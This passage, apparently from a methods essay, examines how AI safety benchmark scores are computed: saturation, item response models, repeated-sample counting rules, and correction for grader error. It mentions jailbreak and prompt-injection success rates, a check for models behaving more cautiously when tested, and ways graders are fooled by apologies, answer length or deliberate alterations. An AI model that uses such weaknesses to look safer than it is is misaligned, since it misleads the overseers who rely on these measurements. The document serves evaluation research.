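| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | Seven languages, 16 topics, no system prompt |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | No system prompt |

Anthropic kept changing the evaluation in 2026, so the fall in scores in this table does not show that Claude became less safe. In the July card, Anthropic attributes Opus 5's lower score than other recent models mainly to answers about illegal substances and disordered eating that gave more detail than harm reduction required. But the February and July tables have no model in common, so it is impossible to tell from them how much of the fall came from harder prompts and how much from the models. Anchor prompts, which a developer keeps unchanged between versions of a suite, would help to separate the two.

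Making prompts harder does not always bring scores down from the ceiling. For the February card, Anthropic generated 70,000 harmful requests in English, many with less explicit intent than its handwritten ones. Opus 4.6 still gave harmless responses to 99.18% and Opus 4.5 to 99.28%. The difference was statistically significant because the sample was large, but Anthropic's reviewers examined the answers and found no meaningful difference in safety.

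Updating prompts can also lower weaker models' scores while leaving the strongest models at the ceiling. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores 14 models from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal) on an older suite and a modernized version of it. The new English prompts lowered the average score by 0.06 and DeepSeek V3.2's by 0.20, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 1.00. The item response model predicts this pattern. If every prompt becomes one logit harder, a pass rate of 50% drops to 27%, while one of 99.9% drops only to 99.7%.

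Anthropic's conversation tests left more room below the ceiling than its single-request tests. In the July card, four of five models scored 100% on single harmful requests about child safety, but all five scored between 86% and 89% in conversations where a simulated user gradually steered the model towards harm. On suicide and self-harm, scores fell from about 99% for single requests to between 54% and 69% for conversations. The conversation tests are far from saturated, but they barely help rank the models, since the margins of error on the suicide and self-harm conversation scores are 9 to 14 points.

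Saturation is also common outside safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis by Akhtar and colleagues that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Old benchmarks were slightly more likely to be saturated than new ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Ranking models by a handful of failures

Suppose one model's true failure rate is 0.2% and another's is 0.4%. On 500 prompts, they would average one and two failures. The safer model would record fewer failures about 61% of the time, tie about 21% of the time and look worse about 18% of the time. On a harder suite, the same 0.7-logit gap could mean failure rates of 33% and 50%, and chance would almost never reverse the order. Confidence intervals for rates near 0% or 100% also need special methods.

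Grading mistakes matter more near the ceiling because there are few real failures. For example, a grader might label 0.5% of safe answers unsafe and make no other mistakes. If a model gives 20 unsafe answers to 500 prompts, the grader adds two or three false failures, about 11% of the recorded failures. If the model gives only one unsafe answer, the grader still adds two or three, but they make up about 71%.

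Mislabeled prompts, like the harmless "political" ones described earlier, also matter more near the ceiling. One mislabeled prompt among 500 limits a helpful model that follows the policy perfectly to 99.8%, so a model that over-refuses can score higher where models are hardest to separate. But testers can read every failure when there are so few. OpenAI's researchers did this for a significant regression on sexual exploitation in the GPT-5 card, and judged that the answers broke policy but were of low severity.

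### Redundant and uninformative prompts

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to six public safety suites. On one set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, 67 of 77 LLMs scored above 0.95, yet their fitted safety ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The researchers take this as evidence that the method can still distinguish LLMs with scores near the ceiling.

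Much of that spread probably comes from the logit scale. Scores of 0.957 and 0.999 mean 43 failures and 1 failure, or 3.1 and 6.9 logits if all prompts are equally difficult. One more failure would lower the higher-scoring LLM from 6.9 to 6.2 logits. The fitted order correlated with the raw-score order at 0.97 or higher on every suite, so the fitted model mostly spreads out the top scores and adds little new evidence about which LLMs belong there.

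The results on redundancy are stronger. Spagliardi and colleagues tested an adaptive method that picks each prompt based on the model's earlier answers. On AIR-Bench 2024, the older version of AIR-BENCH Live, the method used six of the 5,694 prompts to rank unfamiliar models, and its ranking correlated at 0.91 with the full ranking. Six random prompts reached 0.73, and about 50 random prompts did as well as 50 selected ones. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, random selection did as well as the adaptive method.

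*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports similar savings across eight suites and up to 192 models. The prompts' slopes varied about tenfold within every suite. On three suites, about ten adaptively chosen prompts reproduced the model rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. At 50 prompts, random selection estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight suites.

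These studies rank very different models, from small open ones to large commercial ones, which is much easier than separating two consecutive versions of one product. A prompt that every model passes does not help rank them, but it can reveal that a new model has started to fail. Anthropic kept its nearly saturated evaluation to catch clear regressions of this kind.

### More than one dimension

Real models don't always fit the item response model above, which gives each model a single safety level and so implies that a safer model is more likely to pass each prompt. In the February card's English tests of harmless requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of the original prompts and Opus 4.6 refused 0.37%. On harder versions, many with long justifications or academic framing, Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% and Opus 4.6 only 0.04%. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 treated elaborate justifications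 as suspicious, while Opus 4.6 looked at what the user was asking for. The original set included questions about explosives, which may explain Opus 4.6's higher rate there but not Sonnet 4.5's increase on the harder versions.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in models' fitted scores across the eight suites, and three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless ones on the hard part of OR-Bench (the absolute correlation was about 0.7). The audit of 21 models described earlier found almost no such relationship, so the trade-off may depend on the models and suites. A plain average of these suites would partly cancel out differences in refusal strictness, because strict refusal raises scores on some suites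 and lowers them on another.

Even a single suite can measure a mix of traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. Four of its sets plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. They judged three of these to be saturated and analysed the fourth, HarmBench, using answers from 81 models. They hid a fifth of the results and compared how well different item response models predicted the hidden results, using log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions more heavily.

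The best model with a single dimension had a log-loss of 0.322. Using separate dimensions for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text lowered it to 0.258. The copyright dimension was the most distinct, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the tested model memorized it. After the researchers removed the copyright prompts, separating direct requests from scenarios still helped, but only slightly, lowering log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278.

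Combining request types can also create apparent differences between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal, the two groups still differed on 13 of 398 prompts, but they differed on one after matching within each request type. Real differences between the developers remain possible, because the groups contained only 21 and 11 models, many closely related, and the safety labels came from two language models.

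### Difficulty estimated on older models

A prompt's difficulty and slope are estimated from the models that happened to answer it, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed properties of the prompt. If every model passes a prompt, the data show that it is easy for them but not how easy. Slope estimates can also be unreliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, chose the 25 steepest prompts using one half and measured the slopes again on the other. On HarmBench, these prompts kept only 38% of their original slope, and 76% after the researchers added a statistical correction that makes extreme estimates less extreme. Some prompts had looked informative by luck, which can also lead to a prompt's inclusion in a suite of past failures.

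New training can also make some topics easier and leave others as hard as before, so the old difficulty estimates would no longer rank the prompts correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that current methods of estimating ability fail under some shifts of this general kind. Testers can check for this by seeing whether a new model fails the prompts rated hard in the old estimates. Person-fit statistics do this by measuring how improbable a model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its overall score.

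Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used person-fit to look for models that behave more cautiously when tested. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible on every prompt or only on some, and set the check to flag 10% of ordinary models by mistake. It flagged at least 90% of the runs where models were told to be cautious on some prompts, but only 35% of those where they were told to be cautious on all of them. A model that is more careful across the whole test produces much the same pattern of results as a model that is safer.

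## Repeated answers and the rule for counting a failure

On many prompts, a model's probability of failure is between 0 and 1, so it can pass on one try and fail on the next. A tester who collects several answers per prompt has to decide how many unsafe answers count as a failure, and that decision can change the reported rate more than testing a new model would.

### Why the same prompt can pass and fail

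A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Lowering the temperature setting makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one. If the reply to a fraud request has a 97% chance of starting with a refusal and a 3% chance of starting with advice, a few answers in every hundred will probably be unsafe.

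A random seed, the number that starts the random draws, makes those draws repeatable. But neither a fixed seed nor temperature 0 guarantees the same answer twice, because computers round as they add. If you keep three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when you add from the left and 101 when you add the two small numbers first. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software for running models chooses the order of additions based on the size of the job. The possible next tokens can therefore get slightly different scores depending on whether the server processes the prompt alone or with others. If the top two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can swap them, and the model continues the reply from the new token.

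*The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that the computation is often repeatable for a given group of requests but that the group changes with other users' traffic. Outside testers using a commercial service can't control that traffic. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) gives the same warning for refusal tests run on a laboratory's own machines.

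### Seeds, temperature and refusals

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A Claude model labeled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The share of prompts that received more than one label ranged from 18.4% for Gemma to 27.7% for Qwen 3. Among answers given at the same temperature, the share rose from 9.5% at temperature 0 to 19.6% at temperature 1.

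These flips include changes from a refusal to a partial answer with warnings, not only switches between safe and unsafe. The share also depends on the grader. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 27.3% with the Claude grader and 32% with a larger Llama model as the grader. Larsen saw flips at temperature 0, while Zhou and colleagues saw none in two other models. This may be partly because Zhou and colleagues sorted answers only into safe and unsafe.

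A low flip rate doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a model that complied with every request would never flip. Gemma had the lowest flip rate but also refused least often, in 78.5% of answers, compared with 92.5% for Qwen 3.

Out of 20 answers to one request for harmful instructions, 3 were refusals, 9 were partial answers and 8 were full answers, so a single round could have recorded any of these outcomes. Across all prompts, one answer matched the majority label of the 20 answers 92.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.0% with three answers and 97.8% with ten. Larsen concludes that testing with one answer misclassifies about 7.6% of prompts, and recommends using at least three answers per prompt.

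That is sensible advice for a developer who wants to know which prompts cause trouble. But a prompt that fails 40% of the time will count as a failure in 40% of single-answer rounds, so over many such prompts the suite's failure rate is right on average. The 7.6 points therefore don't imply an error of that size in the suite's rate. The majority label is misleading here because the prompt would usually be labeled safe.

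### Rules for counting

Here *K* is the number of answers the tester draws per prompt, and *p* is again the prompt's failure probability. The common rules are:

- One answer: the prompt fails if its only answer is unsafe, which happens with probability *p*.
- Average over *K*: the prompt scores the share of its *K* answers that are unsafe. The expected score is still *p*, with less noise.
- Any of *K*: the prompt fails if at least one of its *K* answers is unsafe.
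- Majority: the prompt fails if more than half of its *K* answers are unsafe.
- Worst case: the prompt gets its worst result over a set of conditions, such as different wordings or successive attempts by an attacker who adapts.

For the any-of-*K* rule, the chance that one answer is safe is 1 − *p*. If the answers are independent, the chance that all *K* are safe is (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one failure is

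1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

The three kinds of 500-prompt suite described earlier all have a single-answer failure rate of 4.0%, but with five answers per prompt the rules separate them:

| Suite | Average over 5 | Any of 5 | At least 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 4% of the time | 4.0% | 18.5% | 0.06% |
| 40 prompts fail half the time, the rest never | 4.0% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| 20 prompts always fail, the rest never | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

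On the suite in the top row, a developer could report about 92 failures, 20 or none from the same 2,500 answers.

The majority rule smooths out random labeling mistakes on a prompt, but it hides any failure that happens less than half the time. If a model fails every prompt 40% of the time, the majority rule gives a failure rate of about 32% with five answers per prompt and about 2% with 101, even though the model is equally unsafe in both cases.

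"Worst case" has at least two meanings. A tester can pick the worst condition separately for each prompt, or the one condition that does worst over the whole suite. In Zhou and colleagues' rewording test, the first method gave Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly twice the failure rate of the second. The second method also exaggerates the failure rate if the tester uses the same prompts to pick the condition and to report its rate. On 500 prompts, the worst of ten conditions that each have a true failure rate of 4% would average about 27 failures instead of 20.

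Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies call both methods "Top-1", and that many leave the calculation out of their released code. Outsiders can rarely correct for this unless the tester has kept the label of every answer.

### Many tries at each prompt

Two models with the same single-answer failure rate of 1% can have very different any-of-100 rates, which count a prompt as failed if any of its 100 answers fails. If the first model fails every prompt 1% of the time, its any-of-100 rate is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the second always fails 1% of prompts and never fails the rest, its rate is still 1%. On a suite of 500 prompts, that is about 317 failures against 5.

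Users who ask once get the same number of unsafe answers from either model. Someone willing to ask a hundred times will get help with most requests from the first model, but with only a few from the second. The choice of rule should therefore depend on which users the tester is worried about. It can also reverse a ranking. A model that fails every prompt 2% of the time beats one that always fails the same 3% of prompts if each prompt is tried once, but if each is tried ten times and any unsafe answer counts as a failure, the failure rates are 18% and 3%.

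For a given average, the any-of-*K* rate is highest when all prompts have the same failure probability, and lowest when some always fail and the rest never do. Putting a suite's average rate into the formula therefore gives only an upper limit on its any-of-*K* rate. Similarly, an any-of-*K* rate gives only a range for the average single-attempt rate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, in which at least one of 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts are independent, the success rate for a single attempt could be from 0.6% to 8.5% against Astra and from 2.1% to 27.0% against Sol. Because those ranges overlap, the rates for one and ten attempts, which OpenAI's chart also gives, are important for comparing the two models.

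Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI averages over queries instead, and reports that resistance to prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in its own test. If every query in that test had the same chance of failure, a rule requiring the model to withstand 15 queries in a row would change the two scores to 56.2% and 96.9%, widening the gap from under 4 points to about 41. OpenAI uses a similarly strict rule for its conversations with adaptive attackers, where the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts, so two percentages from the same card can be based on different rules.

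In the 392-try case mentioned earlier, the published success rates were 0.89 for the method with 392 tries per prompt and 0.31 for the method with one. The study presented the first method as more effective, but a method with only a 0.56% chance of success on each try would reach 0.89 after 392 tries. The methods may still differ in strength, but we can't tell from these two rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving both methods the same number of tries.

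They also tested two old Llama 2 models on 100 prompts, with 49 answers at each of 49 combinations of settings. The failure rate for single answers stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts that failed at least once in 49 answers rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to fail but raised the chance of failure for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. A prompt with a 2% chance of failing on each answer has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 49 answers.

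In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat unaltered, 50 times each at the very high temperature of 2.0. The any-of-50 rate was 0.83. Chu and colleagues had reported 0.31 for one answer per prompt, and 0.88 for the most successful of 17 ways of altering the prompts. The comparison is rough because the graders and temperatures differed, and because 50 answers give a grader 50 chances to raise a false alarm. But it is a good reason to follow Chouldechova and colleagues' recommendation that anyone who reports an any-of-*K* rate for altered prompts also report the rate from repeating the originals.

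### Messages and conversations

In a long conversation, the tester also has to choose whether to count individual messages or whole conversations. OpenAI's standard tests judge only the last reply in a fixed dialogue. In its dynamic tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, a simulated user talks with the model over many turns, and each conversation depends on what the model writes. In the March 2026 card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI reports the share of assistant messages in these conversations that comply with its policies. The description is easy to misread because it also mentions checking whether "any assistant response violates policy", which sounds like a rule for whole conversations. OpenAI used the same message-based measure for Astra in September.

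Suppose a model has 100 conversations with ten replies in each, and 20 of the 1,000 replies break the policy. The share of compliant replies is 98%. If the 20 violations fall in 20 different conversations, only 80% of conversations are free of violations. If they all fall in two conversations, 98% of conversations are. The share of compliant replies is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a model breaks the policy once with many users or repeatedly with a few.

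The compliance rate also depends on conversation length. One violation gives a rate of 80% in a five-message conversation and 95% in a twenty-message one. A model that keeps people talking can therefore dilute its violations with harmless messages, even though a single bad reply may harm a user at risk of suicide. The conversation rate instead makes models with longer conversations look worse, because each extra message is another chance to fail. Two models are easiest to compare if the tester reports both rates and the number of messages per conversation.

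### More answers or more prompts

Suppose a tester can afford 2,500 answers and only wants the average failure rate. These could be five answers to each of 500 prompts or one answer to each of 2,500. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the formula that decides between them. For *n* independent prompts with *K* answers each, the variance of the average rate (the square of its standard error) is

[ Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / *K* ] / *n*.

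Var(*p*), the between-prompt part, measures how much failure probabilities differ from prompt to prompt. It would remain even if the tester knew every *p* exactly, because another sample of prompts would have a different average. E[*p*(1 − *p*)], the within-prompt part, is the randomness of a single answer, averaged over prompts. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the uncertainty from the within-prompt part, while adding prompts reduces the uncertainty from both.

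With one answer per prompt, the split makes no difference. Write θ for the average of *p*. Then Var(*p*) is E[*p*²] − θ² and the within-prompt part is θ − E[*p*²], and they add up to θ(1 − θ). This is the expression in the ordinary standard error, whatever the distribution of difficulty. The distribution matters once *K* is above one, as the standard errors for the same three suites show, in percentage points:

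| Suite | 500 prompts, 1 answer | 500 prompts, 5 answers | 500 prompts, unlimited answers | 2,500 prompts, 1 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 4% of the time | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 40 prompts fail half the time | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 20 prompts always fail | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.39 |

New prompts are always at least as good as extra answers if they cost nothing. They do cost something, since people have to write and check them. If a new prompt costs as much as *c* answers, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to draw about

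*K* = √( *c* × within-prompt part / between-prompt part )

answers per prompt. For the suite in the middle row, with a new prompt as expensive as 100 answers, that is about ten. When the between-prompt part is much larger than the within-prompt part, one answer is enough and only new prompts help. The exception is a fixed acceptance test. The between-prompt part then drops out, and extra answers help as long as any prompt gives mixed results.

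A tester can estimate the split by running the suite twice. A prompt gets one safe and one unsafe answer with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so half the share of prompts with such mixed answers estimates the within-prompt part. On average, 38 of the 500 prompts would get mixed answers in the top row's suite, 20 in the middle row's and none in the bottom row's.

Rerunning the same 500 prompts several times and comparing the resulting rates captures only the within-prompt part of the uncertainty. Reporting the spread of those rates as the full uncertainty is therefore a mistake, one that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* criticizes. On the bottom row's suite, the spread would be zero, although a new set of 500 prompts could easily give a rate of 3% or 5%. Similarly, five answers to each of 500 prompts do not count as 2,500 independent results when computing an interval.

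*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's likeliest answer to every prompt is safe, but 4% of the answers it gives at its normal temperature are not. At temperature 0 the tester would record no failures, but users would still see them at the normal temperature. Lowering the temperature can also move the noise into the between-prompt part, which collecting more answers per prompt cannot reduce. In one coding test in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, the between-prompt part was larger at temperature 0.2 and the within-prompt part was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Raising the temperature changes the rate too. Larsen recorded the least compliance at temperature 1.0, but suspects that the answers had become less coherent rather than safer.

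Extra answers help more when two models respond to the same prompts. The between-prompt part is then the variance of the difference between the two models' failure probabilities, which is small if both tend to fail on the same prompts. In a worked example with 198 questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* finds that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference a tester can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that the within-prompt part is usually larger in such comparisons, but its data come only from tests of correctness. In a safety test where repeated answers always get the same label, as in Zhou and colleagues' check, ten answers would give the tester no more information than one.

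Repeating a prompt also doesn't measure the effect of its wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits the variance into nine parts, including the wording of the instructions and how its effect differs between models and temperatures. Even a thousand answers to one wording would not reduce the variance from these sources, so the tester has to vary the wording as well.

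## Grader errors and how to correct for them

A grader labels each answer safe or unsafe, and some of those labels will be wrong. Sampling more answers doesn't fix this, because the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on them. Changing only the grader can reduce the number of recorded failures from 20 to 10, even though the model is no safer.

### Four kinds of grader

The simplest grader is text matching. A script looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts every reply without one as unsafe. The script costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same label to the same reply, but it checks wording rather than content. It passes a reply that apologizes and then gives the harmful instructions, and fails a refusal that uses none of the listed phrases.

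A trained classifier is a model, often a small one, that has learned from labeled examples to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. It handles new phrasing better than a list does, but it can badly misjudge answers unlike its training examples. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a study whose classifier labeled replies unsafe when they contained only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text. The study's researchers noticed and filtered those replies out.

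A general language model can also grade answers by following a rubric, a written definition of unsafe. A tester can rewrite the rubric to change the definition, but the grader may not follow the new one. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 graders, including general models and specialized safety models. The graders could learn from new information, but they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from the one they learned in training. So a grader may still fail a translation of offensive text even if the rubric, like OpenAI's policies, allows it.

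*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) reports that language models can also label the same answer differently on repeated runs, and that larger models are not always better graders. Some models favour their own output, which matters when a developer uses one of its models to grade another.

Researchers check other graders against human panels, but people are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes too. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety graders, hired labelers had to pass a ten-question quiz. The researchers then reviewed 90 of their assignments and found 95% agreement on whether answers were harmful. Even with agreement that high, false failures can outnumber real ones. If people mislabeled 5% of the safe answers in a 500-prompt round with 15 real failures, they would add about 24 false failures. The corrections below treat human labels as the truth,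 so they can only recover the rate human labelers would have reported.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly unsafe answers that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly safe answers that it flags. If a share θ of all answers is truly unsafe, the grader correctly flags TPR × θ of the answers. The other 1 − θ are safe, and the grader wrongly flags FPR × (1 − θ). Adding the two gives

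observed rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ).

Suppose that the true failure rate is 3% in both rounds of the running example, so each round has 15 unsafe answers and 485 safe ones. Only the grader changes:

| | Grader in round A | Grader in round B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 1.34% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe answers flagged, on average | 13.5 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Safe answers flagged, on average | 6.5 of 485 | 1 of 485 |
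| Observed failure rate | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Share of all answers labeled correctly | 98.4% | 98.6% |

The failure rate appears to halve because the second grader misses more unsafe answers and raises fewer false alarms. The problem is not visible in the last row, where both graders are more than 98% accurate because most answers are safe and easy to label. A grader that labeled everything safe would be 97% accurate here but would miss every unsafe answer.

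False positives distort failure rates most when failures are rare, as in suites near their ceiling, because the grader has more safe answers to mislabel. If the true failure rate θ is 1%, a grader with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 1% will be wrong in slightly more than half of its flags. With the same grader, even a perfect model would have an observed failure rate of about 1%. False flags outnumber correct ones whenever θ/(1 − θ) is less than FPR/TPR.

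False positives also hide improvements. If a developer halves the true failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the same grader's observed rate falls only from 1.89% to about 1.45%, a drop of less than a quarter. Missed failures distort the observed rate less, since a grader that misses a tenth of unsafe answers still catches the other nine-tenths, whether failures are rare or common.

If the grader has the same TPR and FPR in both rounds, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

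observed difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference.

False positives common to both rounds cancel. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* defends imperfect graders on similar grounds, arguing that a grader's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same, unless the change in the model lies entirely within the grader's blind spots. The formula supports this for the direction of a change but not its size. With a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.2%, a true drop of 2.0 points would appear as 1.2 points.

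The argument also holds only if the grader's error rates stay the same when the model changes. Using the same grader in both rounds, or regrading the old answers with the new grader, does not guarantee this, because one model's answers may be harder to grade than the other's.

### Errors that depend on the model

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 0.5. The same grader labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the observed attack success rates are 0.46 and 0.60.

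A grader can be equally accurate on two systems and still give them different failure rates when their true rates are the same. For example, two systems each give 50 unsafe and 50 safe answers. The grader flags 38 unsafe and 8 safe answers from the first system, for a total of 46, and 45 unsafe and 15 safe answers from the second, for a total of 60. It makes 20 mistakes on each system, but most are missed failures on the first and false alarms on the second. For the measured failure rates to be comparable, the grader's TPR and FPR must each match across the two systems.

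Real graders have had different error rates on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that a rule-based grader and GPT-4 both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harmful content, but rarely made this mistake on other models. Another team found that observed attack success fell as models wrote longer answers, which may be because the grader's error rates varied with length. If so, a developer could change its model's measured failure rate by changing the typical length of its answers, without changing their content.

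In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes to features such as output style could also raise a safety grader's false negative rate, the share of unsafe answers it misses, by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. If the false negative rate of round A's grader rose by that much, its TPR would fall from 0.90 to 0.66 and it would record about 16 failures instead of 20. The researchers also found that some graders passed every harmful answer when the answers were altered to deceive them, but such deliberate alterations are rare in ordinary test rounds.

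In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant studied similar surface features, which they call artifacts. They found that an apology at the start of an answer could shift graders' preferences by up to 98%. That figure describes preferences rather than pass-or-fail labels, so it can't be put into the error formula. But it suggests that if a developer trained a new model to apologize more, some graders could judge it safer even if it gave away just as much harmful information.

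Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that graders that agreed more with human labels were not necessarily less affected by artifacts such as apologetic wording. A validation set may contain few apologetic but harmful answers, so a grader can do well on it and still misjudge the answers of a model that writes many of them. Combining several carefully chosen graders made the labels more reliable but did not remove the problem.

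### What the audit can and cannot show

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) makes the most alarming claim about safety graders. The study collected answers to 100 harmful HarmBench requests from four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. It sent the requests both directly and with four kinds of adversarial alteration. A classifier called StrongREJECT screened the answers, and people rated 6,642 of those it flagged from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A score of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the answer's instructions would not have worked.

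The researchers then ran four other graders on a subset of 2,746 answers, split equally between harmful and harmless, so random guessing would be right half the time. Three of the graders were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time overall. HarmBench's classifier was right about 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unaltered requests and 58% of the time on those of a larger Gemma model. The researchers conclude that safety graders do little better than a coin flip in adversarial tests.

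That conclusion is weaker because people labeled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the sample, and the sample left out the easy refusals, which most graders label correctly.

A grader can be accurate on a whole round but much less accurate on answers selected by a similar classifier. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and that a grader flags 45 of those and 95 of the 950 safe ones, so it is right 90% of the time. The screening classifier flags the same numbers, and both flag 42 of the unsafe answers and 60 of the safe ones. Among the answers the classifier flagged, the grader is right on 42 of 45 unsafe answers but only 35 of 95 safe ones. On a sample of these with equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers, its accuracy would be about 65%.

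The audit's description of its sample also contains an error. It gives 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts imply that 22% were harmful and 78% harmless, which fits the audit's statement that higher harmfulness scores have fewer answers. Nearly four in five of the labeled flags were therefore false. StrongREJECT's FPR could still be low, because one of the adversarial methods made up to 10,000 attempts per request. With that many attempts, an FPR of 0.1% could produce about ten false flags for a single request.

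Because nobody labeled the answers that StrongREJECT passed, the audit also cannot be used to estimate how many failures the grader missed. This affects the correction the researchers propose, which multiplies the observed success rate by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In the running example, 13.5 of the 20 flags in round A and 9 of the 10 in round B are right, so the corrected rates are 2.7% and 1.8%. The true rate is 3% in both rounds, but the corrected rates differ by 0.9 points because the correction removes false alarms without adding back missed failures.

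The audit shows more convincingly that the grader flagged harmless answers more often for some adversarial methods than for others. On the smallest model, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction, though the missed failures could change that order again. The audit also gives a reason not to replace people with a vote among graders, because on some requests the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. One grader was right only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. The screening would exaggerate this pattern too, since it selects mistakes that graders share.

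The researchers also offer a subset of 41 requests that are easier to grade, on which average accuracy rises to 70%. Since they picked these requests by grading accuracy in the same data, some of the gain is probably luck. Leaving out requests that are hard to grade also means the failure rate describes a different set of requests.

### Working back to the true rate

If a tester knows the grader's TPR and FPR, the true rate is the only unknown in the error formula. Solving for it gives

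θ = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For round A, it gives (4.0 − 1.34)/(90 − 1.34), or 3.0%. For round B, it gives (2.0 − 0.2)/(60 − 0.2), also 3.0%, so the apparent improvement disappears.

In practice, testers have to estimate TPR and FPR by comparing the grader's labels with human ones, and the estimates can be very imprecise. Suppose human reviewers label 300 answers safe and the grader flagged 4 of them. The estimated FPR is 1.33%, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 3.4%. If the TPR is exactly 0.90, the corrected rate for round A is 3.9% when the FPR is 0.5% and 0.7% when it is 3.4%. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the TPR or from having only 500 prompts.

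The difference between two rounds can be much more certain than either rate, but only if the same grader labeled both rounds with the same error rates for both models. The corrected difference is then the observed 2.0 points divided by TPR − FPR. Across the interval for the FPR, it ranges only from 2.2 to 2.3 points, because an error in the FPR moves both corrected rates by about the same amount.

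Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to combine the sources of uncertainty. They write their formulas for the share of correct answers, but the formulas work equally well for unsafe ones. Let *p* be the observed rate on *n* answers, and let the human-labeled sample contain *m*₁ unsafe answers and *m*₀ safe ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

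[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ ] / (TPR − FPR)².

The first term is the uncertainty from testing a limited number of prompts. The other two come from estimating the TPR and the FPR. Dividing by (TPR − FPR)² makes all three larger, and makes the result useless if the grader is barely better than chance.

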